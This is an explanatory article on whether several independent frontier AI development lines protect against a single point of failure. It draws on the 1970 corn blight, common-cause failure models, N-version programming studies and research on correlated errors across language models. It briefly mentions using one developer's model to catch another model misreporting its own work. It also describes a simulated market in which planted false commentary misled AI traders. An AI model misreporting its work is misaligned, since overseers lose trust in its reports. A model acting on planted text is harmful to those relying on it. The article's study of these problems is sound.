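# Diversity of frontier AI development lines as protection against a single point of failure

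## What counts as an independent line of AI development, and what could fail?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, each with its own staff and training runs, and that separation may make everyone else safer. If one company goes bankrupt, makes a serious mistake or falls into the wrong hands, the others carry on. The field then has no single point of failure, which is a component whose loss stops the whole system. How much protection this gives depends on how separate the companies' models are, and the number of companies can be a poor guide to that. The southern corn leaf blight of 1970 is a well-documented case of this problem in American agriculture.

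### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers that year could buy maize seed from many companies under many variety names, but nearly all the major companies were marketing seed with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, as The Sun's *Tarnished Gold* recounts. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its seed parent. The Texas type has a gene that stops the plant from making viable pollen. Producers of hybrid seed have to keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and this cytoplasm saved them from paying people to pull the tassels off by hand. By 1970 some 85 to 90 percent of the American crop had it, according to Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

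The same gene made the plants unusually susceptible to a new race of a fungus that had previously been a minor nuisance. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the new race's discovery in the Philippines to 1961 and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969. Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed symptoms that autumn, when the next season's seed was already in storage. The following spring he warned that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform" (reprinted in Shike, *When the Corn Died*). Between February and late August that year, the fungus spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario.

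Bruns puts the loss from the blight at 15 percent of the crop and US$1.0 billion. Shike gives 25 percent, which may include damaged maize as well as lost maize. Bauer finds that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of the official forecast of 4.8 billion, but drought caused some of that shortfall, so the blight's share may be a little smaller than the usual 15 percent. The loss was far smaller than the share of the crop that had the weakness, which was 85 percent or more. Dry weather held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt. A shared weakness limits how much damage is possible, but the actual damage depends on how far conditions favour the attack.

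Writers still argue about blame. Bruns treats the epidemic as a warning to seed companies never to narrow a crop's genetics so far again. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, a perspective article in *Phytopathology*, estimates a similar loss (about 16 percent, or $8 billion in current terms) but calls the episode an unlucky result of a useful technique. Both describe the same mechanism, which is what matters for AI.

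That mechanism is a monoculture, a population whose members share a component, so that one cause can harm most of them. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) points out that even genetically dissimilar crops can be vulnerable if they share one susceptible trait. It also points out that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable. The danger arises when the shared trait is the one that the next disease exploits, and in 1970 hardly anybody knew that the crop's shared trait would be.

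### How a developer makes a frontier model

The making of a frontier model has three stages, and a flaw can enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the developer collects a very large amount of text, code and images, then runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in the data. The model gets most of its general knowledge at this stage.

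In post-training, the developer trains the same model further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding outputs that pass a test or that reviewers prefer. The model learns at this stage to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through long tasks. Post-training often includes distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

In deployment, the developer runs the finished model on servers, adds filters and access rules, and charges for its use. Some developers also publish the weights so that anyone can run or retrain the model. Models released this way have "open weights".

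The stage at which a flaw enters development affects how widely it can spread. A badly written filter affects one product, while a factual error or hidden weakness from pretraining can appear in every model that the developer or anyone else later builds on the same base.

### Lines and levels of separateness

A development line, or lineage, is a succession of AI models that one organisation builds from its own pretraining, code, data choices and staff. Lines are a better unit to count than models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi daily, counts 44 models that four companies released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. By this definition, the 44 models belong to four lines. Some of them are hardly separate models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and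 Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

Counting companies can also overstate the number of independent lines. Cognition, an American company that makes coding tools, announced the model SWE-2.1 in late 2026. According to a headline on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* page, Cognition trained it with reinforcement learning (the reward method described above) on an open-weight base from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Cognition has its own owners and staff, but its model builds on Moonshot's. If Moonshot's base has a hidden weakness, SWE-2.1 may well have it too.

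So two lines can be separate at one level and joined at another. Seven levels matter most:

| Level | Two lines are separate if | If they are not, both are exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | no person or company controls both | one sale, bankruptcy or takeover |
| Staff | different people make the technical decisions | one mistaken view of what is safe |
| Code | each has its own training and serving software | one bug in a common library |
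| Data | each gathers and filters its own | the same false or poisoned documents |
| Parent model | neither builds on or learns from the other, or from a common third model | one inherited flaw |
| Hardware | their chips and data centres come from different suppliers | one shortage, fault or outage |
| Jurisdiction | different governments can give them orders | one law, decree or war |

Lines of AI development are rarely fully independent, and it can be hard to judge from outside how independent they are. For example, one developer can own shares in another. Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that at the same time it placed about $26.0 billion of stock privately with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Google builds the competing Gemini models and also sells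 access to Claude Fable 5.2 through its cloud service. A shareholding of this kind does not amount to control, and the two companies still train their own models with their own people. But their ownership is not fully separate, and several of the other buyers are chip companies that supply more than one developer.

### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

The American-owned companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026. The lead among them changes often. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited independent score. The other large American developers are Meta, which makes the Muse models, and xAI, which makes Grok. Thinking Machines Lab, a younger company, has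 been releasing lower-cost models.

In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and Baidu released a lower-cost model with open weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also publish their models' weights. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with the American flagships, though for its price relative to its performance.

Europe is thinly represented. Mistral AI in Paris trains its own general-purpose models, but no European company appears in TecAdmin's table of the November releases or in Elbadil's comparison. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent, so it is part of Google's line and not a separate one, though it does add a second jurisdiction.

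That makes eleven developers on a generous reading of "near the frontier", and perhaps three on a strict one.

### Stoppages, shared defects and harmful lines

A stoppage happens when a line stops training, releasing or serving models, temporarily or permanently. Bankruptcy, a court order, a fire or the developer's own decision to pause could cause one. If other lines are still running, customers can switch to their models. For example, if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.2 a week after its release, its customers could have moved to Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that Fable had just overtaken. They would have had to adapt their software, and some tasks would have gone worse, but they would still have had a frontier model. Extra lines help less when one event stops several together (engineers call this a common-cause failure), so the benefit of each extra line depends on how often that happens.

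A shared defect is the same flaw in models from several lines. Extra lines help against it only if they differ in the component that fails. In 1970, when blight struck corn with Texas cytoplasm, the seed company Pioneer had not yet put its new hybrid, 3369A, into that cytoplasm. One of its scientists gave his father enough of the seed for 15 acres in Indiana. According to Shike, the field stood out so plainly that farmers drove from all over to see it. Another brand of Texas-cytoplasm seed would not have helped, because it would have been vulnerable to the same blight.

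*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) recounts how DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A buyer might run the two distilled models side by side for protection, reasoning that Alibaba and Meta are unrelated suppliers. But if R1 had a weakness to some particular wording and both models inherited it, they would share a single point of failure. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems, made this argument about software monoculture in general. It argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but only machines of a different kind help against an attack that spreads through a common vulnerability.

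Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested how different the models have to be, using small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools:

- In the least varied pool, the models had the same architecture (the layout of the network), training data and training procedure, and differed only in their random starting values.
- In the middle pool, the architecture stayed the same, while the split and processing of the data and the training procedure varied.
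- In the most varied pool, the architecture varied as well.

The researchers then estimated how many distinct attacks it takes to fool a given share of each pool. With small alterations to the images, fooling the most varied pool took substantially more attacks than fooling either of the others, and it kept an advantage with larger alterations. Digit classifiers are very different from frontier models, and the most varied pool was also the most accurate (99.2 percent on average, against 98.0 and 98.3), so better models may account for some of the difference. Still, the result fits the maize case. Like selling the same seed in another bag, retraining a model from a new random start seems to add little diversity.

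A harmful line is one whose models or owners cause damage beyond the line itself. Adding lines may make this kind of failure more likely. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers, and Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. If another developer built an equally capable model and sold it to anyone with a credit card, attackers could buy it despite these restrictions. Each additional line at this level adds another owner who has to choose well. The careful developers' models can help defenders find and repair the same flaws first, but whether that is enough depends on whether defenders find them before attackers do and how quickly people install the repairs.

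A new developer can therefore reduce the risk from stoppages while leaving the risk from shared defects unchanged and increasing the risk that one of the lines is harmful.

### What diversity is meant to protect

People who want several independent lines of AI development have at least four different things in mind, so the subject draws on reliability engineering, research on monocultures in crops and software, conservation biology, and AI governance (the study of who controls AI and under what rules).

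The simplest of the four is continued service. A hospital or tax office that depends on a model needs some adequate model to remain available. Reliability engineers have long studied similar problems with pumps and power supplies. For this purpose, separate data centres and separate owners matter a great deal, while training two models on the same web pages matters much less, unless a flaw from those pages forces both out of service.

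Using one developer's models to check another's depends on the models having separate training data and parent models. A company might ask a model from a second line to review code written by a model from the first, or to look for signs that the first model is misreporting its own work. The review is worth little if both models have the same blind spot. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the case in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper is about agents inside a single organisation, but the same problem applies to a checker from outside. In principle, a single company could get much of the benefit by training two unrelated models, although the same management would then be checking its own work.

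A third aim is for at least one trustworthy line to survive whatever happens to the rest, so that people have something sound to rebuild from. Maize growers had such a reserve in 1971. By Shike's account, the seed companies had enough resistant and partially resistant seed to plant about half a crop, and the rest came from multiplying the sound seed. Two years after the epidemic, the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before, according to Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois. The growers were also lucky with the weather. Bauer names the cool, dry summer of 1971 as the main reason the fungus did not do far more damage in the second year. For AI, the equivalent of the sound seed would be a line whose models behave as their developer reports and whose weights nobody has tampered with. Conservation biologists face a similar problem when they decide how many separate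 populations of a rare animal to keep, knowing that they will lose some.

The last aim is to prevent any single person, company or government from controlling frontier AI. If there were only one line, its owner, or whoever seized it, could decide alone who may use the technology and on what terms. Protection against this requires lines with separate owners in separate jurisdictions. Ten technically unrelated lines that all answer to one government would count as independent for a customer worried about outages, but they would give a citizen worried about that government little more protection than a single line would.

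## How much safety does each extra line add?

Extra lines add the most safety when they fail independently. If each line has the same probability, p, of failing in a given year, and one line's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that all n lines fail that year is pⁿ. When p is 0.1, the chance that no line is still running at the end of the year is 10 percent with one line, 1 percent with two, and 0.1 percent with three. The 0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate of how often frontier developers fail.

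Each new line divides the remaining risk by ten, so each removes less risk than the one before. The second line removes 9 percentage points, the third removes 0.9 and the fourth removes 0.09. If the lines fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is the product of their separate chances of failure, even when those chances differ. Adding a start-up with even odds of surviving the year would therefore still halve the chance of losing every line.

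### When one survivor is not enough

If only one line survives, it can still supply AI to hospitals and tax offices, but its owner has sole control of frontier AI and nobody can check its models against a competitor's. Avoiding either problem requires at least two surviving lines, or more generally at least k of the n lines.

The chance of meeting that requirement is the sum of the chances of all the acceptable outcomes. The chance that exactly j of n lines survive is C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j lines out of n. With three lines and p = 0.1, the chance that all three survive is 0.9³, or 0.729. There are three ways for exactly two to survive, and each has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. The total is 0.972, so the chance of ending the year with fewer than two lines is 0.028. The other entries in this table come from the same method:

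| Lines at the start | Chance that none survives | Chance that fewer than two survive | Chance that fewer than three survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | – |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.0523 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00046 | 0.0086 |

If two lines must both survive, the risk of failure is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single line, because losing either one is enough to fail. Reducing the risk to 1 percent or less takes two lines if one must survive, four if two must survive, and five if three must survive. These figures cover a single year. Over many years, losses accumulate unless new lines replace those lost, a problem for which conservation biologists have methods.

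### Failures with a common cause

All of these numbers depend on the assumption of independence, which engineers learned long ago not to trust. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, so that one can fail without harm, but both read the pressure through the same small pipe. If solids plug the pipe, both sensors fail at once.

K. N. Fleming introduced a simple way to allow for this in 1975, when the nuclear industry was leading the study of such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes Fleming's beta-factor model as perhaps the most common approach across industries. In the model, a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that affect every component, and the rest, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect that component alone.

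Applied to AI, a common cause strikes with probability βp, and each line also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. Every line fails if the common cause strikes or if all n lines happen to fail separately:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

(The sum slightly overstates the risk, because it counts twice the years in which both things happen.)

If p and β are both 0.1, the common cause has a probability of 0.01 and each line's own failures have a probability of 0.09. With two lines, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.09², or 0.0181. The table compares this case with independent lines and with a lower and a higher β. All the inputs are illustrative.

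| Lines | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 | 0.0349 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 | 0.0303 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

In the β = 0.1 column, the second line removes most of the risk that extra lines can remove, the third removes most of what is left, and the fourth and fifth together do almost nothing. The risk can never fall below βp, which is 0.01 here. Two fully independent lines would have the same risk, so in this example no number of connected lines protects better than two independent ones. Loosening the connection helps more than adding lines after the third. With three lines, halving β lowers the risk from 0.0107 to 0.0059, while adding two more lines lowers it only to 0.0100.

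Engineers make components less likely to fail together by looking for what Rausand and Lundteigen call coupling factors, which are any features the components share, such as their design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. They can also work on the root causes of failure, for example by making each component sturdier, which reduces separate failures as well as joint ones.

The right value of β is hard to know. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for the controlling electronics and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from about 0.1 percent for a design with the best grade on every factor to 30 percent for one with the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that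 the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary and are not explained. Both checklists were made for industrial equipment, so they don't give a value of β for AI companies.

The model also assumes that a common cause stops every component, which is often too pessimistic. A fault at one cloud provider might stop only two of five lines. A sixth line with a different provider would be worth having, but the simple formula would show no benefit from it. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to causes that stop two components, three, and so on. Estimating these probabilities requires records of many past failures, and frontier AI has few.

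### Averaging answers is a different problem

The beta factor suits questions about losing lines, but a different calculation applies when people pool the models' answers. Say an insurer asks several models to estimate the damage from a flood and takes the average. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but an error that all the models make stays in the average however many models the insurer asks.

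Variance is the usual measure of how large such errors tend to be. Call the variance of one model's error σ², and call the average correlation between two models' errors ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of AI trading agents, write the variance of the average of n errors as

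(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second does not. With m fully independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of lines, which is the number of independent lines that would do as well:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, two lines count as 1.33, three as 1.5, five as 1.67 and ten as 1.82. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of lines counts as less than 2. This value of ρ is again illustrative, though close to the correlation Ross and colleagues measured in their trading scenarios.

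This effective number is a poor measure of survival. In the earlier example of five lines, with p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the chance that two particular lines both fail is 0.0181, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. The correlation between their failures is therefore (0.0181 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.09. With ρ = 0.09, the averaging formula gives an effective number of 3.7 independent lines, with a ceiling of about 11. But the risk of losing all five lines is about the same as the risk of losing both of two independent lines.

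Both answers are correct. The averaging formula describes how much the share of working lines varies around its expected level, and most of that variation comes from lines failing separately. The beta-factor model describes the risk of a rare year in which every line fails, and nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause. An effective number can refer to either averaged errors or total loss, so anyone who quotes one needs to specify which.

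### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers have been testing the independence assumption since the 1980s. Their interest came from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm unless other versions share it. This research provides evidence about shared defects but little about stoppages, since two companies can make the same programming mistakes and still go bankrupt at different times.

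By the mid-1980s, some safety systems ran two versions of the same software. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals to red when its two programs disagreed. Two versions were enough because both systems could respond safely to a disagreement. Neither system would catch an error if both programs made the same one.

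In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which describes an experiment to measure how often that happens. Students at the two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

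The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1 percent. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, about ten times as many. On two of them, eight programs failed.

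The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot that it can also be 180. The shared faults that the researchers had examined all turned up at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other people's programs.

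Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some of these critics had misstated what they did. They had tested one small program and originally claimed only that N-version programming can be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, which a tenfold excess of joint failures supports. They did not claim that it never works.

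### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained this in 1985 by arguing that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) restates their argument and applies it to AI models that write and check code.

Suppose 99 inputs in every 100 are easy and no program fails on them. The remaining input is hard, and half of all programs fail on it. An average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005 × 0.005 of the inputs, or one in 40,000. But two programs can fail together only on the hard inputs, where each has an even chance of failing. Both will fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 400. Joint failures are therefore a hundred times as common as the simple calculation predicts, even though the programmers never spoke to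 each other or copied anything.

The chance that two programs fail together is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. If the same inputs are hard for both, the covariance is positive.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that the covariance can also be negative. If the second team in the example used a different method that had trouble with a different 1 percent of inputs, each program would still fail on 0.5 percent of inputs, but the two would never fail together. That is better than independence, under which they would sometimes fail together by chance. To get this benefit, the teams have to choose methods with different weak points, because separating the teams is not enough.

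For AI, this argument favours variety of method over a larger number of similar developers. Ghanem notes that under IEEE 1012, a widely used software verification standard, the people who verify a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the people who build it. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they built on the same base model or trained on the same public code. He recommends measuring how often a particular pair of systems fails together, and using checks of a different kind, such as a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. A proof avoids the blind spots that trained models share, at least for the kinds of fault it covers, but it cannot help if the specification is wrong.

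### Programs written by AI models

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and several from Google and Alibaba. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on one million random inputs.

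More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, nearly four times the about 115 expected if failures were independent, though this excess is smaller than the one in 1986. Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two conditions in the specification, which require finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of them computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. The same mistake appeared in different programming languages and in programs from different companies' tools. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

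Voting still reduced failures. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI is useful in practice. Much of the improvement comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Voting cancels its mistakes whenever the other two programs are right. Voting would have helped far more if the programs had failed independently. With the same failure rates, an average group of three would then fail on fewer than one input in a million. In at least 5 percent of the actual groups, the majority was wrong on 419 inputs, because two or more of the three programs had the same flaw.

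A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, threw out programs that failed basic tests, and simulated majority votes among the rest. The average chance of an entirely correct result rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. In both cases, the gain was 43 or 44 percent of what independent failures would have brought.

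The choice of models mattered most. When all the programs came from one model, voting delivered only 27 percent of the possible improvement with three programs and 24 percent with five. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference, so a developer can't get much diversity from a single model by changing the instructions. With the best-matched pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, voting delivered 59 percent with three programs and 69 percent with five. This somewhat supports Littlewood and Miller's advice to pick partners with different weak points, although even this pair did worse than programs that fail independently would have.

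The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Many that had failed on different inputs, and so looked unrelated, had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same wrong approach, which used overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Counting joint failures can therefore understate how much two models have in common.

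Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so their percentages may not hold for the development lines that matter most here. They chose short problems with precise instructions and one right answer, and they expect no more independence in ordinary software projects, where instructions are vaguer.

No combination of models in the study beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was entirely correct 98 percent of the time, while its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97 percent. A customer who knows which model is best, and cares only about accuracy on problems like these, would do better to use that model alone. But the researchers could rank the models because they knew the right answers. A customer whose preferred model has an undiscovered flaw can't rank them this way, and a second model might give a different answer, which could lead somebody to look into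 why.

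## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

A group of companies can lose out by all using the same model, even when it is the most accurate model available to each of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple hiring market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. The loss in this market occurs in ordinary use, without the kind of shock that most warnings about monoculture involve, such as a new race of fungus.

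Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own evaluator rank the candidates, or it can buy an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

Suppose, for illustration, that three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The algorithm ranks them correctly 90 percent of the time and in exactly the reverse order the other 10 percent. Each firm's own evaluator makes the same mistake 20 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, then whenever it errs one firm hires the worst candidate, the other hires the middle one, and nobody hires the best. If both use their own evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired only when both evaluators err, which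 happens 4 percent of the time. Working through every case gives these averages:

| What the firms use | Value to each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 5.00 each | 10.00 |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its evaluator | 5.77 with the algorithm, 4.77 with the evaluator | 10.54 |
| Both use their own evaluators | 5.14 each | 10.28 |

If the other firm uses the evaluator, a firm gets 5.77 by using the algorithm and 5.14 by using the evaluator. If the other firm uses the algorithm, it gets 5.00 and 4.77. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get 5.00 each, which is less than the 5.14 each would get if the algorithm didn't exist. Their combined total is highest when one uses the algorithm and the other uses the evaluator, but neither firm wants to be the one with the evaluator.

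Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on each ranking must on average be better than that ranking's second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking error meet both conditions, but not all do. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In a case with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

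The losses in their examples are small. In one, the firms end up about 4 percent worse off. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since proved a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. The best achievable total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof assumes that a ranking is always more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate this assumption arbitrarily badly, the limit disappears. A hidden defect could violate it, because a model may be wrong more often than right on the inputs that trigger the defect. The limit is therefore much less reassuring about shared defects than about everyday inaccuracy.

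The two firms in this market share mistakes because they buy their models from the same vendor. Buying from different vendors would help only if those vendors' models make different mistakes.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

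That is well above chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, later analysed data from the same two leaderboards, one of which has four options per question and the other typically ten. If models chose among the wrong options at random, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. But models don't choose at random. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and a tempting option can attract two models that have nothing else in common.

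Whatever its cause, this agreement makes it less effective to check one model against another, because comparing two answers reveals a possible error only if they differ. With 60 percent agreement, the comparison would miss three in five of the questions that both models get wrong. The total number of such questions depends on how accurate the models are and how far their errors overlap.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same provider, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

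Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a measure of similarity that corrects for this. Jo and colleagues give a simplified version. Call the two models' accuracies p₁ and p₂, and the number of options per question K. If the models had nothing in common beyond their accuracy, they would agree on this share of the questions:

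expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1)

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to pick the same wrong option. The similarity score is then

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected from their accuracy alone, and 1 means they always give the same answer. For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions should agree on about 65 percent of them. If they agree on 75 percent, their score is 0.28.

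Goel's group found that similarity rises with capability, as Ross and colleagues recount, which fits what Kim and colleagues saw. The trend is bad news for anyone relying on several frontier lines, since these are by definition the most capable. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but other developers' models may share a larger part of those that remain. In the beta-factor model, p falls while β rises, and the risk that no extra line can remove, βp, could go either way. If errors fell from 10 percent of answers to 5 percent while the shared part rose from 20 percent to 50 percent, βp would go up from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

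### Seven models in a simulated market

In September 2026, Ross and colleagues tested the same trend on a task with no multiple-choice options. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios in which a share's price differed from its true value by a known amount. They also varied the recent price movement, the volatility and the views of analysts.

Buying an underpriced share or selling an overpriced one is the right response to a gap between price and value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to this gap and subtracted that part of its trades. They then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together in all 21 pairs of models.

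The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the two models shared a provider together accounted for 58 percent of the variation between pairs, but only capability was a significant predictor. The result was similar when the researchers measured capability by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons.

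The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging more models reduced it, but never below 0.010. The ratio is 2.1, so by the averaging formula for the effective number of lines, even a large number of models counts as only about two in this task.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation, but they have little evidence for this. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and compares 21 pairs drawn from seven of them. Only three of these pairs are from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a provider. The pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small, cheap versions well below the frontier, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

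It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from mistakes. A sensible trader considers analysts' views as well as the gap, and two sensible traders who read the same view will tend to move in the same direction. The subtraction removes only the response to the gap, so the remaining correlation may reflect good shared reasoning as well as bad.

The researchers also simulated a whole market, in which AI traders dealt with others who bought and sold at random. They tested one model at a time. As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely, so agreement between traders was useful while their information was good. Then the researchers gave every AI trader the same false commentary, with eight items per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only AI traders, the price ended up five to seven times as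 far from the true value as in one with only random traders.

The false commentary misled all three models tested this way. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary only 68 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did, 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The experiment did not include a market with several models, but since the same text misled models from both Google and Anthropic, it would probably have misled a mixture of the three too.

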